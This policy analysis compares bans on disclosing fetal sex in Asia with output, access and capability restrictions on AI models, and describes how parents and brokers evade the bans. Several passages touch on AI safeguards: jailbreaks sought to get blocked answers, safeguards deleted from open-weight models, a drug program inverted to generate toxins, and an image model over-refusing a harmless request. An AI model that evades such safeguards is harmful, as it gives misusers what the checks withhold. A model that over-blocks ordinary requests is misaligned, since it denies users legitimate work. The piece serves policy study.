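# Restricting what a capable system may disclose versus restricting the capability itself: evidence from fetal sex-disclosure bans and frontier AI models

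## Restricting what a system says, who may use it, or what it can do

Routine ultrasound scans in pregnancy can show the fetus's sex as well as its organs and limbs. In several Asian countries the law lets the operator see the sex but forbids telling the parents, because some couples who want a son will abort a daughter. These disclosure bans still allow ultrasound to be used. Pew Research Center's *India's Sex Ratio at Birth Begins To Normalize*, an analysis of Indian survey and census data, reports that clinicians scanned 78% of pregnancies in the five years before the 2019–21 national health survey, up from about a quarter in a similar period before the 2005–06 survey. Operators usually identify the sex correctly. In the audit behind *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations*, the recorded sex differed from the newborn's in only 7 of 1,938 exams, and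 sonographers had marked it "uncertain" in 13. Some of those exams came after 30 weeks, so the error rate may be higher on the earlier scans that matter for sex selection. One of the seven errors concerned a patient who had asked not to know the sex. The sonographer entered "female" in the database but left it out of the report to the patient's doctor. Disclosure bans try to make operators withhold the sex in the same way from parents who do want to know.

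Large AI models raise a similar problem. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a program can often explain how to break in through it. The developer may train the model to refuse requests for help breaking in, or add a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks the ones it classifies as forbidden. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that hand most biology and chemistry questions to a less capable model, a substitution called a fallback. Fable 5 still has the ability to answer these questions. People who want the blocked answer look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give it anyway.

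### Three kinds of restriction

An output restriction leaves a capability in place but forbids or blocks certain answers. Examples include bans on sonographers disclosing fetal sex and classifiers that block an AI model's answers. Output restrictions can let harmful answers through, and they can also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-blocking. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives an early example of over-blocking, in which OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

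An access restriction also leaves the capability intact, but limits who may use it. India allows the sale of ultrasound machines only to registered bodies. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted.

A capability restriction makes the system unable to do something. For AI, the simplest method is data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Anderljung and Hazell again give examples from image generation. OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from DALL-E 2's training set, and Stability AI did something similar for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

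The closest ultrasound example is a scanner that hides the genitals. DW, the German broadcaster, reported on a team in Hyderabad building one, whose leader, Uday Desai, said that with the genitals blocked "people will not be able to misuse this device". *A Deep Learning Approach for Masking Fetal Gender in Ultrasound Images* (2021) describes software that masks the region in live video for everyone except an authorised practitioner. For the person at the screen this is a capability restriction, because an operator who cannot see the genitals cannot be bribed to reveal the sex. But the probe still collects the echoes, and anyone who removes the software has an ordinary scanner again, so to an engineer it looks more like an output filter. The exemption for authorised practitioners adds an access restriction. Which label fits depends on where one draws the boundary of "the system", and the same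 ambiguity arises with AI models.

Real regimes combine the three kinds of restriction, partly because restricting output depends on restricting access. A rule about what sonographers may say achieves little if anyone can buy a scanner and operate it in secret. The dependence is stricter for AI, including frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anderljung and Hazell point out that filters and user checks generally require the developer to keep the model on its own servers and let people send it requests, because someone who has the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can probably switch the safeguards off. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, users could switch the safeguards off by deleting a few lines of code.

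Regimes also combine restrictions because adding one can allow another to be loosened. The Association of Healthcare Providers of India, which represents about 15,000 hospitals according to The Indian Practitioner's *AHPI Advocates AI-Enabled Ultrasound to Mask Fetal Gender*, has asked ultrasound makers for machines that follow a fetus's development without revealing its sex. In exchange for this limit on what the machines can do, it hopes for easier access to scans. ThePrint's *Ultrasound that doesn't reveal sex of foetus in the works* reports that the change is expected to help mainly in complicated pregnancies, where the present controls hinder scanning.

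### The Misuse Chain

Why restrict the tool or its answers at all, when the law could wait for the harm and punish whoever did it? Anderljung and Hazell, who wrote their paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, approach this by breaking misuse into steps, which they call the Misuse Chain. Someone acquires the capabilities needed, carries out the misuse, and causes harm by some route, after which others respond. A government or a company can step in at the capability stage, try to reduce the harm while it is happening, or act afterwards. (Their phrase "capability restrictions" is broad. It takes in filters and limits on users as well as changes to what a model can do.)

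Their example of toxic molecules shows why the steps matter. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalises molecules it predicts to be toxic, and reversed that setting. In a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it generated over 40,000 toxins, some with a predicted lethality above that of the nerve agent VX. To hurt people with the list, somebody would still need precursor chemicals and a way to make and spread the product. At least two early interventions are therefore possible. The developer can keep the program on a server that withholds results above some level of toxicity, and firms that synthesise chemicals can screen their orders. Anderljung and Hazell suspect that controls on the chemistry matter more than controls on the software.

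The chain fits fetal sex selection fairly well. The capabilities are a scanner, a person who can read the scans, and access to abortion. The misuse is finding out the sex to abort a girl, and the response is prosecution. A disclosure ban breaks the chain early, at the point where the operator would tell the parent the sex.

Intervening at the abortion instead of the scan would be far less precise. Pew Research Center estimates that sex selection accounted for about 9.0 million abortions in India between 2000 and 2019, or about 450,000 a year. It also cites a 2018 study in *The Lancet* that estimated 15.6 million induced abortions of all kinds in India in 2015. Together, these figures suggest that around 3% of abortions are sex-selective. Other researchers estimate more missing girls than Pew does, but their figure of 10.6 million for 2000 to 2017 still implies less than 4%. Police who targeted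 abortions would mostly be investigating women who had other reasons, and most of those abortions are done with pills outside any clinic. The scan is one of the few points where sex-selective cases look different from the rest, because somebody has to find out the sex.

### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Nearly every measure against misuse also gets in the way of legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they express it as the product of two ratios:

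Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on the misuses ÷ average effect on the uses)

One sentence in their paper inverts the second ratio, but the equation fits their argument. The product of the two ratios is the harm a measure prevents divided by the good it destroys, so a result above 1 favours the measure.

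A hypothetical filter receives 1,000 requests, 10 of them from people who mean harm. If an average misuse does ten times as much damage as an average honest use does good, the Value Ratio is about 0.10. If the filter stops 90% of the misuses and 5% of the honest requests, and nobody it blocks gets the answer elsewhere, the Targetedness Ratio is 18 and the product is about 1.8, so the filter is worth having. If half of the people it rightly blocks do get the same answer elsewhere, the filter is just as accurate, but its average effect on misuse halves. The product falls to 0.9, and the filter does more damage than it prevents.

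A ban on disclosing fetal sex looks excellent on the first part of the Targetedness Ratio. Outside a limited set of medical reasons, doctors do not need to tell parents the sex, so the ban withholds one fact and leaves the rest of the examination unchanged. Parents who merely wanted to know lose something too, though most of them can wait a few months. The ban's effect on misuse needs closer attention. If a couple is refused at one clinic and told the sex at the next, the ban does nothing to prevent that misuse, however carefully lawmakers chose which fact to withhold.

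The first part is harder for AI filters, because the forbidden answer is often the useful one. Anderljung and Hazell give the example "what are the most effective ways to hack this network?", which could come from an attacker or from someone hired to protect the network, and the wording doesn't show which. They suggest looking at a user's behaviour over many requests, since someone who repeatedly makes suspicious requests is more likely to be misusing the system than someone who makes one. They add that such measures often work best when few people know the details, as speed cameras do when drivers don't know where they are. Secrecy doesn't help a disclosure ban, because the parents know exactly which fact the operator is withholding.

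### When to restrict a capability

Because early intervention is blunt, Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act later in the chain, when more is known about what a person has done. They make an exception under three conditions. First, measures at the other stages are insufficient. With nuclear weapons, for example, defence is difficult and retaliation risks escalation, so states try to stop the weapons from spreading. Second, the potential harm is high, either relative to the benefits, as with an app built to undress people in photographs, or in absolute terms, as with a program that is useful for medicine but could also produce new toxins. Third, a targeted measure exists that reduces misuse much more than legitimate use. The paper's abstract presents these as joint conditions, but the body treats each as a consideration that strengthens the case for intervening early.

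Disclosure bans meet these conditions fairly well, at least on paper. Policing abortion would be a poor substitute, the harm runs to millions of missing girls, and the ban covers only one fact. But the conditions test whether a restriction is warranted, and people may still evade a warranted restriction. Anderljung and Hazell accept that some people might get round controls on toxin-predicting software by training their own. They argue that it is still worth reducing the number of actors able to cause harm. That defence is reasonable when evasion takes skill and money. It is much weaker when evasion takes a phone call, and only evidence can settle which is true of a given restriction.

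### Reading a sex ratio

For the disclosure bans, much of that evidence is in birth statistics, which are reported in two ways. The international convention is boys per 100 girls. The natural value is about 105, and Our World in Data's *Gender Ratio* gives the World Health Organization's normal range as roughly 103 to 107. India usually reports girls per 1,000 boys, for which the natural value is about 950. A rising number therefore means fewer girls relative to boys under the international convention, but more under India's.

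NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, reported 918 girls per 1,000 boys at birth in India for 2022–24, citing the Office of the Registrar General's *Sample Registration System (SRS)-Statistical Report 2024* (2026). Dividing 100,000 by 918 gives about 108.9 boys per 100 girls. The same calculation gives 102.7 for Kerala, which had 974 girls per 1,000 boys, and 114.7 for Uttarakhand, which had 872. The national average therefore obscures the difference between states with no visible shortage of girls and states with a severe one.

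The 2019–21 health survey put India at 108 boys per 100 girls, with a margin of error of one either way, so a figure of 108.9 from another source is not evidence that the ratio has worsened. The official series also differ from each other. A government answer to the Lok Sabha (2021), the lower house of India's parliament, also contains the figure 918, but for 2014–15 and from the health ministry's own information system, which showed a rise to 934 by 2019–20. Combining the two series would show an improvement and a relapse that may never have happened. The child sex ratio is a different measure. It counts girls per 1,000 boys among living children aged 0 to 6, so it reflects deaths after birth as well as selection before it.

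Fetal sex-disclosure bans and AI output classifiers both have to work against people with a reason to defeat them. Some parents want a son badly enough to break the law, and an ultrasound operator can charge to reveal the sex with a word or a nod. Anthropic expects the same pressure on its classifiers, including from people who could make money from cyberattacks.

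## What the laws on fetal sex disclosure forbid and how they are enforced

In 1978, the Indian government banned fetal sex tests in public hospitals, but private clinics could still sell them. Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai, passed an Act in 1988 that banned them there too. The national law, Parliament of India's *The Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques (Prohibition of Sex Selection) Act, 1994* (1994), is usually called the PCPNDT Act. It came into force in January 1996, and amendments passed in 2002 took effect in February 2003.

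The Act's core provision, section 5, forbids anyone to communicate the sex of the fetus to the pregnant woman, her relatives or any other person "by words, signs, or in any other manner". Section 6 forbids anyone to use ultrasound or another test for the purpose of determining the sex. So on paper the Indian law is slightly more than an output restriction, since it also limits what an operator may look for. In practice, section 6 depends on the operator's purpose, which is hard to observe. A radiologist told South First that the probe sometimes comes close to the genitals when he measures the thigh bone (*When ultrasounds go 8K, India's sex-selection ban faces new test*, 2026). The Act makes an exception for doctors testing for sex-linked diseases such as haemophilia.

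The amendments added a ban on selecting sex before conception. They also prohibit advertising any method of determining or selecting sex, "scientific or otherwise", in any form, including on the internet. The advertising ban therefore applies to astrologers as well as clinics.

### Who is liable in India

| Who | First offence | Later offences |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor, clinic owner or clinic employee | Up to 3 years in prison and a fine of up to 10,000 rupees | Up to 5 years and 50,000 rupees |
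| Husband, relative or anyone else who seeks the test | Up to 3 years and 50,000 rupees | Up to 5 years and 100,000 rupees |
| Advertiser | Up to 3 years and 10,000 rupees | No higher penalty |

For a first offence, a husband who asks for the test faces a maximum fine five times the doctor's. The doctor's fine, roughly $100, is small for someone who owns a scanner, and the threat to the doctor's licence probably matters more. Once a court frames charges, the state medical council is supposed to suspend the doctor's registration. A first conviction removes the doctor from the register for five years, and a second does so permanently.

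Unless the family proves otherwise, courts must presume that the pregnant woman's husband or another relative compelled her to take the test. A woman who was compelled commits no offence by seeking it. This protects women who had little choice and makes it safer for a woman to testify about what the operator told her.

Police can arrest without a warrant, bail is at the court's discretion, and the parties cannot settle privately. But a court can take up a case only on a complaint from an official called the Appropriate Authority, an officer authorised by the government or the Authority, or a person or group that has given the Authority 15 days' notice. In many districts the Authority is a senior government doctor, so much of the enforcement depends on how keen one official is to prosecute other doctors.

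### From the conversation to the machine

A spoken "boy" or "girl" leaves no record, and a coded phrase is even harder to prove. The people who hear it usually wanted to know, so they have little reason to report it. Because investigators need something they can inspect, Indian lawmakers have over the years added more and more duties covering the scanner, the room where it is kept and its paperwork.

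Every clinic with a scanner must register. According to Radiopaedia's *The Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques (Prohibition Of Sex Selection) Act*, a summary for radiologists, the certificate lasts five years. The clinic must report any change of equipment, staff or address, and by the fifth day of each month it must send the authority a report of the previous month's tests. Since 2003, it has been illegal to sell a scanner to an unregistered buyer. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare told parliament that a May 2011 rule change allows officials to confiscate unregistered machines. The national supervisory board's 2018 minutes, kept by the ministry, record a plan to monitor manufacturers, importers and refurbishers as well, so that they would sell only to registered facilities.

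Portable scanners are hard to regulate through registered premises, so the amended Act extends the definition of a clinic to include any vehicle or place where someone uses a portable device that could reveal the sex. The Act also forbids prenatal testing at unregistered places, so an operator who takes a hand-held scanner to a woman's home breaks the law even if he says nothing about the sex. Vehicles can be registered too; the form for district returns in Government of Bihar's *Quarterly Report on Implementation and Working* has a line for mobile clinics. Portable devices remain a concern, and Press Information Bureau's *Union Health Minister Shri J P Nadda convenes 31st Meeting* (2025) lists them among the "emerging digital-era challenges", along with online advertisements for sex determination.

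For each scan, the operator must also complete Form F, recording who referred the woman, which of 23 medical reasons applies, and the number and ages of her living sons and daughters. The details about her children can help an inspector, because a woman with two daughters and no son is more likely to be under pressure to find out the sex of the fetus. The woman signs a declaration that she does not want to know the sex, and the operator declares that he has "neither detected nor disclosed" it. The claim not to have detected it must often be untrue, since an experienced operator can hardly avoid noticing.

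Under the 2003 amendments, any gap or mistake in this record counts as a breach of the ban on determining or disclosing the sex, unless the operator proves otherwise. Doctors have challenged this rule in court and lost. *Dr. Ramesh v. State of Maharashtra & Anr* (Karol, 2026), a Supreme Court judgment, concerned a doctor whose scanner officials had seized in 2016. He argued that the blanks in his forms were inadvertent, but the court held, in the words of Supreme Court Observer's *Deficiencies under PCPNDT Act, 1994* (2026), that blank columns "cannot be treated as trivial clerical or technical errors". By then he had already recovered his machine and his registration. The ruling decided only that a magistrate had been right to open the case, so ten years after the seizure a trial court still had to establish how serious the violations were.

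A blank box on a form may not mean that a crime took place, since an honest but careless operator leaves gaps, while a corrupt one can fill in the form perfectly and still tell the parents. Karol quotes a 2019 ruling in which the court said that such records are often the only means of checking that a clinic is not selling the information. That is a fair argument for keeping records, but a weaker one for treating a clerical gap as equivalent to disclosure. The rule makes convictions easier to obtain, but a conviction need not mean that anyone told a parent the sex.

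To catch the disclosure itself, investigators send a pregnant woman to pose as a client and ask the sex of the fetus. The decoy has to be really pregnant because the operator will see the scan, and this must limit how many such operations anyone can run. Das Gupta (2017), in *Is banning sex-selection the best approach for reducing prenatal discrimination?*, mentions stings by journalists and activists, and police visits to clinics that nobody had complained about.

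The Appropriate Authority can summon witnesses, demand documents, issue search warrants, and enter premises to seize and seal possible evidence. Officials who act in good faith are immune from suit. An unlawful search does not necessarily end a prosecution. In September 2026, the Punjab and Haryana High Court refused to dismiss a complaint against an ultrasound centre on that ground (Chishti, 2026, *Illegal Search Doesn't Automatically Warrant Quashing Of Criminal Complaint*).

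Local officials have used these powers unevenly. In a 2016 report, the Asian Centre for Human Rights found that authorities did not carry out regular inspections, kept poor records, and did not properly map or track ultrasound machines. Some states are now trying software. Odisha has introduced online registration and a digital Form F, and it verifies the identity of the women scanned, according to Medical Dialogues' *Odisha tightens PCPNDT Act enforcement with stricter ultrasound clinic inspections*.

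### Technical limits inside the scanner

Scanners that mask the genitals would make much of this policing unnecessary, but they are still only proposed. India already has a narrower technical limit, which applies to AI software that turns grainy 3D scans into lifelike portraits for parents to share. South First reported in February 2026 that central authorities approved these products because the vendors enhance only the face, hands and upper body.

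Like the masking software, this restricts capability only from the clinic's side, because the underlying capability remains in the models, according to South First. It is also weaker, because the operator can still see the ordinary scan underneath.

Regulators have been much stricter about diagnostic AI, which would look for abnormalities in the scan. Bharadwaj KSS, whose company Endimension Technology makes AI tools for X-rays and other scans, asked about ultrasound and learned that India does not allow AI for it at all. The worry is that a model trained on foreign scans labelled by sex may learn to recognise sex. He thinks a developer can train a model to give only certain outputs, much as a doctor can know the sex and not tell. Indian law allows this arrangement for doctors but not for software. South First attributes the difference to scale, since one system would apply the same learned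 patterns to thousands of scans. That reason has some merit, although software cannot be bribed as a doctor can.

### South Korea, China and Vietnam

South Korea banned testing for fetal sex in 1987. Park, in *Fetus Sex*, gives the maximum penalty as three years in prison or a fine of 10 million won, and the government could also cancel a doctor's licence. In 1990 the health ministry suspended the licences of eight doctors for performing the tests, and the media covered the suspensions widely. Enforcement tightened again in 1994. Das Gupta considers such a ban far easier to enforce in South Korea than in India or China, because the country is small and regulates its health sector closely. South Korea hardly enforced its 1973 law against most abortions. Das Gupta calculates that there were about 0.79 abortions per live birth in 2005.

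Prosecutions of doctors later became very rare. When the Constitutional Court heard challenges to the ban in 2008, the government said that courts had convicted only two doctors since 2004. A ministry official told the same hearing that about 2,500 of the 340,000 abortions in 2007 were done because of the fetus's sex. Two convictions in four years cannot have been much of a threat to doctors, though the eight suspensions may have frightened them in 1990.

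China prohibited sex-selective abortion in 1994 and tightened the rules repeatedly from 2001. It penalised people whom the other countries did not. Das Gupta describes a national monitoring campaign in the 2000s in which private clinics faced fines and the loss of their equipment, and informers received rewards. Doctors in public hospitals could lose their jobs. The government also penalised local officials who underperformed. In places that allowed a second child, couples caught selecting the child's sex lost permission to try again. Indian officials have no comparable power over parents because India does not require permission to have a child.

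Vietnam's 2003 Population Ordinance prohibited sex selection, but according to Nhan Dan's *Efforts to curb sex ratio imbalance at birth*, evasion was widespread because the ordinance had no concrete control measures and only light sanctions. In December 2025 the National Assembly passed a Population Law, in force from July 2026. It requires the suspension of practitioners who disclose a fetus's sex, unless knowing the sex is necessary to diagnose or treat a genetic disease.

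New fines took effect slightly earlier, on 15 May 2026, and Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam to levy higher fine of up to $570* (2026) lists the amounts. A practitioner who determines and discloses the sex by ultrasound, laboratory test or pulse diagnosis now pays 7 to 15 million dong ($266 to $570), up from 5 to 10 million, and loses their licence for one to three months. Fortune-tellers who predict the sex pay 5 to 7 million, as does anyone who ends a pregnancy because of the sex. That apparently includes the woman herself, whom Indian law would presume to be a victim. Medical staff who knowingly perform such an abortion face the heaviest penalty, a fine of 25 to 30 million dong and a suspension of six to twelve months.

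These fines are small compared with what the trade can earn. Reporters from the same newspaper found in early 2025 that some specialists would arrange IVF with embryo sex screening for 200 to 250 million dong. The largest fine in the decree is at most 15% of that fee. Suspension should be a stronger deterrent, provided inspectors detect violations. The population experts in Nhan Dan want more inspections, electronic monitoring of scans, and criminal prosecution where deliberate disclosure has serious consequences.

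### What India's case counts can show

India publishes surprisingly many enforcement figures, but they are hard to reconcile. The cumulative totals under the Act come from a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament (2020), and from a ministry briefing that both ThePrint and Indian Bureaucracy's *29th Meeting of the Central Supervisory Board* reported.

| Total up to | Cases | Convictions | Doctors' licences suspended | Source |
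|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | 2,048 | 271 | not given | Indian Bureaucracy |
| March 2020 | 4,641 | 607 | 142 | Rajya Sabha |
| July 2023 | 3,563 | 713 | 145 | Indian Bureaucracy |

A running total cannot fall by a thousand, so the officials who compiled these figures must have counted different things as cases. The totals for convictions and suspensions do rise over time. The courts are also slow. In the 2020 figures, 3,107 of the 4,641 cases were still pending. If each conviction closed one case, about 40% of the finished cases ended in conviction, which is not a bad rate. Delay looks like a larger problem than the conviction rate, and it continues after cases leave court. In March 2026, disciplinary action against 34 doctors was still pending with medical councils in Maharashtra, according to Medical Dialogues' *PCPNDT Violations*.

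State figures are even harder to interpret, because a high case count may reflect more crime or more active enforcement, and the published table doesn't separate the two. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act* (2024), an answer to the lower house, lists cases and convictions by state over about three years, totaling 615 and 82. Rajasthan registered 158 cases and obtained 3 convictions. Gujarat registered 4 cases and obtained 9 convictions, which is possible only because courts were deciding older cases. Uttarakhand, which has one of India's worst sex ratios, had 39 cases and no convictions.

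Seizure counts probably overstate how often officials catch illegal sex disclosure. Officials had sealed and seized 3,521 ultrasound machines nationwide by March 2023, Business Standard reported. Gujarat alone then sealed 974 in about two years, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat seals 974 sonography machines in two years over illegal sex determination* (2026), but the state registered only 28 cases of communicating the sex of a fetus between 2023 and 2025. Despite the headline, many of those machines were probably sealed over registration or paperwork.

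The newest count, which is also the most specific to the disclosure ban, is 184 cases of communicating fetal sex across India in 2023–25, or about 61 a year (Kshatriya, 2026, *Gujarat accounts for 15.2 pc of India's foetal sex communication cases*). The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare keeps no central record of how many sex-determination tests take place, so there is no official figure to compare this with. The best available comparison is Pew's estimate of about 450,000 sex-selective abortions a year between 2000 and 2019. At that rate, there would be one case for roughly every 7,000 sex-selective abortions. Even if the practice has since fallen by nine-tenths, there would be one for every 700. Neither ratio includes illegal scans that showed a boy.

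## How parents learn the sex despite the ban

India registers only about 61 cases a year of communicating fetal sex, partly because the operator has to say so little. Fetal sex is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the operator can convey it with any two signals the parents can tell apart. If the operator congratulates only the parents of boys, other parents can infer from silence that they are having a girl. A forbidden answer from an AI model is usually much longer, which gives a filter more text to recognise it by.

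Vietnam's health ministry says many doctors, particularly in private clinics, hint at the sex by telling parents that the baby "takes after the father", is "like the mother" or is the "same as the first child" (VietnamPlus, *Health ministry proposes heavier fines to curb gender-selective practices*). The last phrase is especially hard to police, because an inspector has to know the first child's sex to understand it. If a government banned all these phrases, doctors would agree on new ones. *Gender and corruption in Viet Nam's health sector*, a study from U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, also refers to documented cases of doctors and nurses taking informal payments to reveal the sex.

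Some Indian doctors have disclosed the sex in code, such as by the colour of their ink. For *Online tech sales fuel sex-selective abortions in India*, an investigation for the news site SciDev.Net, Mishra and Jain (2026) interviewed a 28-year-old woman from Uttar Pradesh whose husband and in-laws took her for what they called a routine check-up. The doctor told her to pray for a report in blue pen instead of red. She understood only after the scan, when the doctor congratulated her on the blue pen and her in-laws patted her husband on the back. The family had paid 25,000 rupees. In Maharashtra, a doctor wrote "100 per cent", meaning a boy, on the hand of an activist posing as a client.

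Families who pay to learn the sex of a fetus rarely report the scan. The woman may not have wanted the scan or its result, but to complain she would have to report her own husband. Officials therefore tend to learn of cases from outsiders. In Karnataka, community health workers on a routine round noticed that a pregnant woman was growing weak, and officials traced her scan to a racket in the next state (Deccan Herald's *Karnataka health officials uncover prenatal sex determination racket in inter-state decoy operation*). Two of the 2026 cases below began with videos on social media, and most of the others began with confidential tip-offs.

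Officials have also given clients a reason to keep quiet. Indian law presumes that relatives compelled the woman to take the test, but in a case from May 2026 police booked three pregnant women along with their husbands. The following month, the Haryana government warned in a statement that both undergoing and conducting the test carry three to five years in prison. Even if the courts disagree, a woman who reads that warning is unlikely to go to the police.

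### The broker trade

A willing doctor with a registered scanner can tell a couple the sex using only a code. In June 2026, Haryana officials sent a woman who was 17 weeks pregnant to a hospital in Gurugram, near Delhi, with 40,000 rupees in marked notes. The radiologist allegedly took the money, scanned her and told her the fetus was male. Officials then found the notes in his cupboard, according to The Tribune's *Illegal sex determination racket busted at Gurugram hospital*. But most of the 2026 cases involve more people, and the scan takes place outside a hospital.

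Brokers find clients for the illegal tests. In the Jhunjhunu district of Rajasthan, an agent offered a discounted test to a woman whom Mishra and Jain call Manisha. She was two and a half months pregnant and already had a daughter, which made her a likely customer. She was working with a local charity as a decoy, and in 2023 police arrested the radiologist who scanned her in the back of a van in the desert.

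Scanners are easy to obtain. Rajan Chaudhary, who runs the charity, told Mishra and Jain that sellers supply portable machines with little verification, even where the buyer needs a licence. New and used machines cost between 200,000 rupees (about $2,150) and 5 million rupees, and refurbished ones cost 60–70% less than new ones. Some doctors keep a second, unregistered machine and rent it out. Near Pune, in Maharashtra, police arrested a man with no medical qualification who allegedly used a Chinese-made scanner linked to a phone app by Bluetooth (Deccan Chronicle's *Pune Sex Determination Racket Busted; Main Accused Used China-Made Device*). Police had already arrested his alleged supplier in a similar case elsewhere.

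With a scanner this small, the operator can work almost anywhere. In July 2026 the Hindi newspaper Deshbandhu reported scans inside a moving car in Ghaziabad. Shukla's *Pune Rural Police Arrest Key Aide In Illegal Sex Determination & Foeticide Racket* reports that a doctor and her aide in Pune allegedly used a farmhouse and a flat, and that clients' money went into the aide's bank account. In Salem, Tamil Nadu, officials gave two decoys 23,000 rupees each for scans in a private house that a broker had arranged. When the officials raided it, some of those present attacked them and escaped, the Tamil newspaper Theekkathir reported in August 2026.

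De Sarkar (2026), in *Illegal sex determination racket busted in Haryana-UP joint operation*, gives the clearest account of how the people involved work together. On 26 May a pregnant decoy went to a clinic in Sonipat, Haryana, where a man told her to bring 35,000 rupees for the test to a road junction the next day. There another man told her to follow his vehicle, and three more pregnant women joined her. At a roadside restaurant a new driver took over. He drove two of the women away for their scans and brought them back, then took the decoy and the remaining woman to a government childcare worker's house in a village in Amroha, in neighbouring Uttar Pradesh. Police caught the operator there as he tried to run away and abandon his portable machine. Because the scans were done away from the Sonipat clinic, an inspector could have searched it that morning and found no illegal scanner.

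Each state enforces the ban itself, and enforcement varies widely. Sabu George, an activist who has worked on the issue for over four decades, told Mishra and Jain that couples often travel to other states to avoid detection. Once they cross the border, their home state's officials need help from the authorities there. Haryana's teams followed a car to Gaya in Bihar, where a test cost 50,000 rupees (ThePrint's *Teams from Haryana bust interstate sex determination racket in Bihar's Gaya* (2026)). They also traced Gurugram clients to a private house in Bijnor, Uttar Pradesh, through a go-between who took her advance online (ThePrint's *Gurugram health dept busts illegal fetal sex determination racket in UP* (2026)). In the south, a woman questioned in October admitted taking pregnant women from Karnataka to a village in Maharashtra (Nair's *Karnataka*, The News Minute). Strict enforcement in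 one state can therefore displace testing to another instead of ending it.

If the fetus is female, the network often arranges the abortion too, and can make most of its money from it. In Chhatrapati Sambhajinagar, Maharashtra, a group that allegedly included two trained nurses charged about 15,000 rupees for the test and hundreds of thousands for an abortion, according to Punjab Kesari's *Illegal abortion, sex determination racket busted in Maharashtra; 4 held, mastermind absconding* (2026). In the Karnataka case *Sardamma Dasegowda v The State of Karnataka*, the prosecution alleged that a couple learned through intermediaries that they were expecting a third girl, and that the woman took abortion pills and bled so heavily that night that she needed treatment.

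Some of the tests are fake. Chaudhary said the scanner in Manisha's case was not fully functional, and other agents show families pre-recorded videos of fetuses on a laptop. A swindler has a good reason to say "girl", because he can then sell the family an abortion, after which they may never learn the truth. If he says "boy" and is wrong, they find out at the birth. Manisha's radiologist told her it was a girl and asked whether she wanted to abort on the spot. Faked tests lead couples to abort boys about as often as girls, so this harm does not show up in the sex ratio.

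| Where clients came from | Where the scan took place | Date of report | Price in rupees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pune district | Same district | June 2026 | 5,000–15,000 | Deccan Chronicle |
| Chhatrapati Sambhajinagar | Same area | April 2026 | About 15,000 | Punjab Kesari |
| Salem area | Private house near Salem | August 2026 | 23,000 | Theekkathir |
| Gurugram, Haryana | Bijnor, Uttar Pradesh | June 2026 | 25,000–40,000 | ThePrint |
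| Sonipat and nearby, Haryana | Amroha, Uttar Pradesh | June 2026 | 35,000 | De Sarkar |
| Gurugram, Haryana | Hospital in Gurugram | June 2026 | 40,000 | The Tribune |
| Jhajjar and nearby, Haryana | Gaya, Bihar | June 2026 | 50,000 | ThePrint |

Clients from Haryana paid far more than clients around Pune. The price has to cover drivers and brokers, and active enforcement may raise it, but incomes also differ between the two places, and seven cases are too few to separate these causes. The campaigner Varsha Deshpande gave Mishra and Jain a wider range, from 5,000 rupees in poor rural areas to 200,000 in cities.

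These arrests show that a market exists, but they are weak evidence of its size. The reports mostly repeat police allegations that no court has yet tested. Haryana appears so often partly because its officials run so many decoy operations, even outside the state. Estimates vary even for a single operator. The man arrested near Pune said he examined 15 to 20 women a month, while a senior police officer put it at 30 to 50. Free Press Journal's *Man Held For Conducting Over 500 Illegal Sex Determination Tests In Daund* (2026) gives a total closer to the man's estimate. Sumathi BG, an activist in Bengaluru, guesses that registered cases are less than 1% of all cases.

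### Blood tests and embryo selection

Disclosure bans developed around ultrasound, but couples can now learn the sex from a blood test. A pregnant woman's blood carries fragments of DNA from the placenta. If a laboratory finds pieces of a Y chromosome among them, the fetus is almost certainly male. The test works from about the seventh week, well before ultrasound can reliably show the sex, so it leaves more time for an abortion with pills.

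India's Act forbids using any test to find out the sex, so a blood test for this purpose is as illegal as a scan. But inspectors spend much of their effort on scanners and the clinics that hold them, and a couple can courier a tube of blood to a laboratory in another country. Medical Dialogues reported that Delhi's government has banned transfers of genetic samples to curb sex selection. None of the 2026 cases above involved a blood test. Perhaps few couples use them, or perhaps the police have no good way to find the ones who do, since they have no van to follow or machine to seize.

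Embryo selection avoids both the scan and the abortion. A clinic fertilises several eggs, tests the embryos' chromosomes, and transfers one of the chosen sex to the womb. South Korea forbids this, as India has since 2003, but no law stops Koreans from having it done abroad. Korea JoongAng Daily's *'I decided my child's sex over the phone'* (2025) describes a woman with one daughter who went to a clinic in Bangkok in 2024 to have a son. The clinic emailed her about the embryos every day, and she chose the sex by phone. She paid 450,000 baht ($14,200), roughly ten times the price of ordinary IVF in Korea. Back in Seoul, she told her maternity clinic only that she had had IVF overseas. She had known the sex since before she was pregnant, so she did not need her doctors to disclose it.

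She said most of the people who asked her about it already had children and wanted one of the other sex, so not every couple who pays for this wants a son.

### When punishment deters

In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated crime as a decision in which the offender weighs the gain against the likely punishment. For a provider who is indifferent to risk as such, an illegal test is worth selling when

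F > p × C

where F is the fee after expenses, p is the chance that the test leads to punishment, and C is the cost of the punishment in money, including whatever value the provider puts on years in prison and a lost career.

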